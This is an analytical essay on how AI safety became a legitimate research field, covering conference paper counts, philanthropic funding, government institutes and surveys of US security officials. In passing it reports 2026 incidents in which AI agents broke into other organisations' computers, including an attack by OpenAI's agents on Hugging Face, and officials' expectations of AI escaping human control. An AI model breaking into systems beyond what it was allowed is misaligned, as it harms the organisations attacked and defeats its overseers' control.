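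It is also hard to say what would count as distraction. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles on AI one year, 40 of them about bias, and 200 the next year, 60 of them about bias. Bias has fallen from 40% of the coverage to 30%, but the number of articles about it has risen by half. Someone defending the extinction stories would point to that rise. A critic could reply that without those stories there would have been 80 articles about bias, a claim nobody can check because it depends on articles that were never commissioned.

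The limited evidence doesn't suggest that warnings about existential risk drew attention away from present harms. News articles from 2022 to 2024 still mentioned privacy and bias more often than existential risk. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were more common after the warnings of spring 2023 than between ChatGPT's release and those warnings. Interest in all aspects of AI was growing then, so these searches may have increased despite the warnings.

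Funding for the critics' own organisations also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. It also gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI and had received $570,000 over five years in 2021. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so the August awards may partly reflect decisions made before the extinction statement, though that is less likely for the November promise.

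President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, after a summer of warnings about extinction. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had complained that same month that talk of hypothetical existential harms diverts money and legislators' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, though not out of fear of extinction.

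British politicians were divided. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation, although it did not rule out a catastrophe. The article argues that a debate between extinction and immediate harms, as people in rich countries define them, still leaves out much of what AI could do to the global South. It gives the example of the disinformation campaigns Kenya experienced before chatbots existed.

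The strongest evidence that existential risk crowds out other worries is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks were on subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with current harms. Critics could reasonably see this as the distraction they had predicted. But if the government had not been worried about extinction, it might have held a summit on bias or no summit at all.

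## Did textbooks and press coverage make the field legitimate?

Publicity probably helped AI safety win its first large grants, in 2015. Co-writing the standard textbook made Stuart Russell an obvious choice to run a research centre. But the field stayed small for years. Most of its growth came after the release of ChatGPT, from researchers with no known link to the organisations that had been warning about existential risk.

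### Papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a LessWrong post, counts the AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers the conferences had accepted since 2019.

| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
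| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The conferences also grew, but that explains little of the 2024 jump in safety papers. If safety papers had kept their 2023 share of all conference papers, there would have been about 136 in 2024 instead of 370.

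Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found the same jump in 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The share on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The two counts are not independent, because they overlap on three conferences and used language models from the same family. But they agree on the trend even though Silva is a critic of the field and BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in it, paid for the LessWrong count.

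*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still called AI safety a "nascent research community". The field had no conference of its own, though the big AI conferences already held regular workshops on it.

The field's size depends heavily on the definition. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks technology research, uses a very broad one in *Still a drop in the bucket* and counts about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023, around 2% of all AI research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition, that any project meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI is AI safety, and argue that it conflicts with how people in the field talk about their work. A study of biased hiring software would count under that definition, but neither of the conference counts would include it.

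Few of the conference papers are directly about catastrophe. In Silva's count, 72% are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 of 2,182 are mainly about keeping control of an untrustworthy system, deception by AI, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. In the LessWrong count, 101 of 2,328 papers are in the same four categories. The share depends heavily on the classifier, but it is below 5% in both counts.

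Silva concludes that the catastrophic risks behind the field's public case are almost absent from its published research. That goes too far, because some people study interpretability to catch a system that hides its aims, and their abstracts may not say so. But a reviewer can accept such a paper without believing anything about extinction, just as a lecturer can set the textbook's off-switch problem as an exercise in decision theory. The conferences have therefore accepted the research as legitimate without necessarily accepting the argument that inspired it.

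### Money

The first grants drew on Elon Musk's $10 million and came soon after the publicity of 2014 and the Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015. Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* on 1 July that 37 teams would share about $7 million over three years. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided part of the money. The institute had planned to give about $6 million in this round, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*.

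The grants averaged roughly $190,000 a team, a modest sum in computer science, but almost 300 teams applied and only about one in eight received one. Some applicants probably already wanted to work on the subject and lacked the money, while others probably described their existing work in new terms because funding had become available.

A year later Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to start Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Legitimacy was an explicit aim of the grant, since Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* lists the benefit of "establishing AI safety research as a field" among the reasons for it. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2021 with $11,955,246, more than twice the first grant, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

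Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, now commits far more than these sums to AI safety. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its grantmaking on these subjects reports AI safety commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and, on current plans, more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about 63 times the original five-year grant to Berkeley.

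The *AI safety funder bulletin* is an online list of eleven funders. Its estimates add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Many are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70% of the 2025 total and 55% of the 2026 total. A field that gets more than half its philanthropic money from one donor could, in principle, exist because of that donor's opinions.

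The conference papers suggest that most safety papers now come from outside the organised safety community. The LessWrong count searched the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a link in five of nine papers in 2019 and in 150 of 954 in 2026, a thirtyfold rise in the community's own output. The search missed an estimated tenth of the affiliations, but even allowing for that, more than 80% of the 2026 papers came from people with no visible connection to the community. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, around 5% of the total.

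Philanthropy may still have mattered indirectly, by paying for the early work that later researchers built on. The count also leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, where the dedicated organisations publish much of their research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that people worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths.

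### Companies and governments

Companies began working on AI safety well before ChatGPT. Burden's history describes two early sets of tests. DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, from 2017, tested whether programs moving around simple grids would exploit loopholes in their rewards or cause damage along the way. The best algorithms of the time did badly. OpenAI's Safety Gym, from 2019, used three-dimensional courses full of hazards. These tests were as useful for self-driving cars as for superintelligence, so a company could fund them without taking a position on extinction.

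Governments got involved later. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the institutes' names but kept the offices. The countries at Bletchley also commissioned a regular scientific report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, each nominated someone to its advisory panel.

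The governments that supported the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had agreed that the subject deserved an official scientific report and had left its content entirely to the experts. The report states that it doesn't necessarily represent those governments' views. In May 2014, Hawking and Russell could name only four non-profit institutes that studied such questions seriously.

### How a textbook or a headline might build a field

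People who credit textbooks and the press with making the field legitimate think that students learn from textbooks which subjects belong to their discipline, that popular books attract researchers and donors, and that famous signatories make it safer for others to speak.

There is hardly any direct evidence that textbooks led researchers into the field. Nobody seems to have studied whether Russell and Norvig's pages on risk led readers to work in it. In Field's survey of AI experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, which suggests that many readers skipped those pages or forgot them.

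The textbook's effect on Russell's own standing is easier to see. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016), the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the Berkeley centre, introduced him as the co-author of "the standard textbook for AI students". A donor who wants to make a subject respectable needs a respectable person to lead it, and no outsider could have offered that credential. The authority the book gave him came mostly from its thousand pages on search and probability, and would have been much the same without the three and a half pages on the end of humanity.

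There is better evidence that books won supporters for the field. Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014 and was funding research within six months. Judea Pearl credited Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) with making him worry about AI.

The best source on ordinary researchers is a sociological study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that people interested in existential risk and effective altruism have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. The community sustains itself through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

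The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who is looking for people who care about the ethics of technology. The student joins a student group, then reads *Superintelligence* there, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. Ahmed and colleagues write that this approximates a real path, but they don't count how many people took it. Bostrom's arguments probably persuaded some members of such groups. But millions of people have read alarming books without changing careers, and the groups also chose the book, discussed it and told readers what jobs to apply for.

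Newspaper coverage is harder to link to anyone's career. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio said they changed their minds because of what new systems could do. Coefficient Giving's head of grantmaking gives similar reasons for expecting powerful AI sooner: rapid progress, programs that write software largely by themselves, AI companies' revenue and everyday experience of using AI.

People may underrate how much headlines influence them. They also have to know an argument before new evidence can make it seem urgent. Bengio had accepted most of Russell's logic by 2019, so when ChatGPT changed his estimate of the timeline, he already had a reason to find the new estimate frightening.

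The third mechanism is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether the professors who signed the 2023 extinction statement made other researchers feel freer to talk.

### What the dates rule out

The third edition of the textbook reached students from about 2010, but no obvious change followed in the next four years. Researchers began to scale up neural networks successfully in 2012, but that had not yet led to much safety work either.

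The strongest evidence that publicity helped comes from 2014 and 2015, when *Superintelligence*, the attention from famous readers, the letter and the money followed one another within about a year. Burden first writes that the book's publicity "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding. The chapter's conclusion is that progress has exploded "due in no small part" to the book and to deep learning, but Burden offers no new evidence in between, so the first claim is safer. Even in those years, the effects of publicity overlap with those of deep learning, which also gave researchers working systems to test. Burden describes how a largely theoretical field became an experimental one.

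Russell and Norvig moved their discussion of the risk to chapter 1 of their textbook in 2020. Safety's share of conference papers was 0.7% in both 2020 and 2021, and 1.0% in 2022. The chapter may have had a delayed effect, since a student who read it in the autumn of 2020 might have started a doctorate in 2022 and published a first paper in 2024. But students start and finish at different times, so their papers would probably appear gradually. A share that nearly triples in a single year looks more like the result of people already in the field changing subject.

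Researchers submitted most of the papers accepted in 2024 between the autumn of 2023 and the following spring, after ChatGPT, GPT-4, both open letters and Hinton's departure from Google. The dates can't separate the effects of these events, but the papers' subjects help. Red-teaming and alignment training require a capable language model to attack or train. By 2023 researchers could download several or rent access to them, whereas even a frightened researcher in 2015 had much less to experiment on.

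AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, provides another test. News articles from 2022 to 2024 mentioned bias and privacy each nearly twice as often as existential risk, so if the amount of coverage drove research, ethics should have grown at least as fast as safety. Silva found that ethics stayed at 5% to 7% of accepted papers from 2020 to 2025, while safety's share grew about thirteenfold and overtook it. Ethics had less room to multiply because it started from a higher base. The comparison still counts against the idea that researchers respond to the amount of coverage, though it doesn't rule out that they follow Hinton and Bengio.

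Companies had commercial reasons to want this research. They use alignment training to turn a program that continues any text into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses to explain how to make a bomb, and customers pay for such assistants. Silva counts 398 papers on alignment training, and many of them could have been written even if nobody in the industry had heard of Bostrom.

A sudden loss of funding also helps show how much the field depended on it. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, gave a large amount to existential-risk causes through the FTX Future Fund. His exchange went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved. Ahmed and colleagues credit the fund with helping to bring these ideas into the mainstream, but conference papers on safety doubled the following year and more than tripled the year after that. Some recipients had already received their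 grants, so the test isn't perfect, but the field clearly didn't need the fund to keep growing.

The incidents of 2026 came too late to explain most of the growth. AI companies began disclosing break-ins by their own systems in July. By then, ICLR and ICML had chosen their papers for the year, and Coefficient Giving had doubled its spending in 2025. The incidents may have led it to give more since then. It recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, but it was already supporting Redwood's work before the incidents.

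### The price of publicity

Journalists introduced the 2015 grants through the famous people who were afraid of AI. Fortune (2015) opened its article by asking what Hawking, Gates and Musk had in common, and soon had to explain that the disasters they feared were not the Hollywood kind with terminators. Universities also led with famous names. When Bostrom's institute and its counterpart in Cambridge received £1 million from the programme, the University of Oxford's headline was *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Musk's name made the research easy to dismiss as a billionaire's hobby.

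The field's connection with effective altruism has been a longer-lasting problem. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises Ahmed and colleagues' concerns that the field relies heavily on trust and reputation, that everyone in it may come to think alike, and that a small group has outsized influence on policy. When members of one movement run the forums, make the grants and write the forecasts, outsiders struggle to tell how many of them reached a conclusion independently. Bankman-Fried's collapse also damaged organisations that had done no more than accept his money.

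Some critics object to the movement's ideas as well as its structure. Silva, drawing on work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, connects its view of intelligence with early twentieth-century eugenics and points out that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. As Silva acknowledges, the study's definitions classed most research on bias as ethics rather than safety, so some separation was inevitable. An idea's origins don't show whether it is true, but a researcher who objects to the people associated with the field may avoid it regardless of its arguments.

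Academic opponents now examine the case for existential risk in detail. In *AI going rogue?*, a journal article, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) reviewed the case's hidden assumptions and concluded that regulators should focus more on how people embed AI in society and less on the worst imaginable outcome. Scholars seldom review ideas that everybody ignores, so even hostile papers like this one are a sign that the subject has become a normal one to argue about.

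### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics who say AI companies profit from frightening people have several suspicions. One is that the warnings serve as advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful, and powerful products attract investors. Another is that the warnings are meant to bring about regulation that favors large companies. Suppose a government requires safety tests that cost $10 million a year. A company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 1% of it on them, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. A large company might therefore welcome the rule, and describing AI as extremely dangerous would be a good way to get it.

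Critics also object to the companies' own conduct. The companies kept building the technology after their leaders signed the extinction statement. They also wrote their own safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would make them add safeguards. Silva notes that they designed these frameworks internally, without democratic debate, and that in most of them discrimination doesn't trigger safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a related complaint from a journal's special issue, that a small group of industrialists limits what people can say in computer science publications.

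Money from the industry is also reaching the field directly. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 but may give $250 million in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. That would make it the third-largest donor on the bulletin's list. Researchers who depend on its money might hesitate to say that OpenAI should stop.

Marketing can't explain where the argument came from. Wiener and Good published their warnings decades before anyone had an advanced AI system to sell, and Bostrom and Russell published theirs without running AI companies. Marketing also fits badly with some of the most important recent warnings. Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak out. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, and other employees criticised their companies in public. Companies that admitted their own systems had broken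 into other organisations' computers invited lawsuits and investigations, so the admissions made poor advertising.

Speaking against one's own interest is good evidence of sincerity, but people who leave AI companies over safety now give up less than they once did. Coefficient Giving now has a programme to find and fund people who will start ambitious safety projects, and it looks especially to staff of the leading AI companies. It recently approved $160 million for a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the current and former company employees whom Palisade interviewed. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute. Someone who resigns over safety in 2026 may have an offer within weeks, which wasn't true in 2015, so a resignation is now weaker evidence of sincerity, even though the person may be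 entirely sincere.

A statement can also be both sincere and profitable, so we learn little from working out the motive. What a company proposes is more informative. It gives up much more by supporting a rule that would delay its own next product than by supporting one that mainly burdens its smaller competitors.

### Policymakers in 2026

American national security officials take the danger seriously, at least in private. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, questioned 111 of them between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior National Security Council staff, and 93% had worked on AI policy (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

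The main results appear in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026):

- 72% ranked misuse of AI by adversaries among their top three threats
- 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI
- 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050
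- 33% expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it

If everyone answered both questions about catastrophe, at least 21% of respondents put the chance below 5% and still considered it too high or the most they would accept. That standard is demanding, but much looser than the one airlines meet.

These officials seem less pessimistic than AI researchers. In the December 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar, which is far worse than 10 million deaths. The officials were asked about outcomes by 2050, while most of the researchers were given no deadline, so some of the difference may come from the questions. Like the public, the officials worried most about people using AI as a weapon.

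The sample was small and not random. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, supported the survey, although the Forecasting Research Institute helped run it. At the launch, the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, overstated one result. She said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but only a third expected it. However, the survey closed just before the first big incidents became public, and she expected those to have raised the numbers.

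Several respondents worried about the industry's influence over people like themselves. One wrote that policymakers had "no independent capacity for evaluation" and depended on companies for expertise. Another said the policy community was badly placed to tell hype from technical reality. Officials in this position can reasonably believe the warnings and also suspect the companies of using them.

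Elected politicians disagree more, largely along party lines. President Trump called the warnings a hoax, denying both that the subject is legitimate and that the conclusion is right. Hamza Chaudhry, who works on national security at the Future of Life Institute, had little hope of quick legislation. "Congress is slow, and these days it's slower than usual," he said at the launch in September. He suggested looking for measures the executive branch could take under existing law. He also wanted American officials to raise AI with their Chinese counterparts before Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping.

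Of the 42 respondents who answered the cybersecurity questions, 93% favoured mandatory regulation of AI's risks to computer systems. The institute said that this strong consensus, expressed anonymously, had not led to broad public calls for regulation. Three years after the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement about extinction, many national security officials still preferred to remain anonymous when giving their views.
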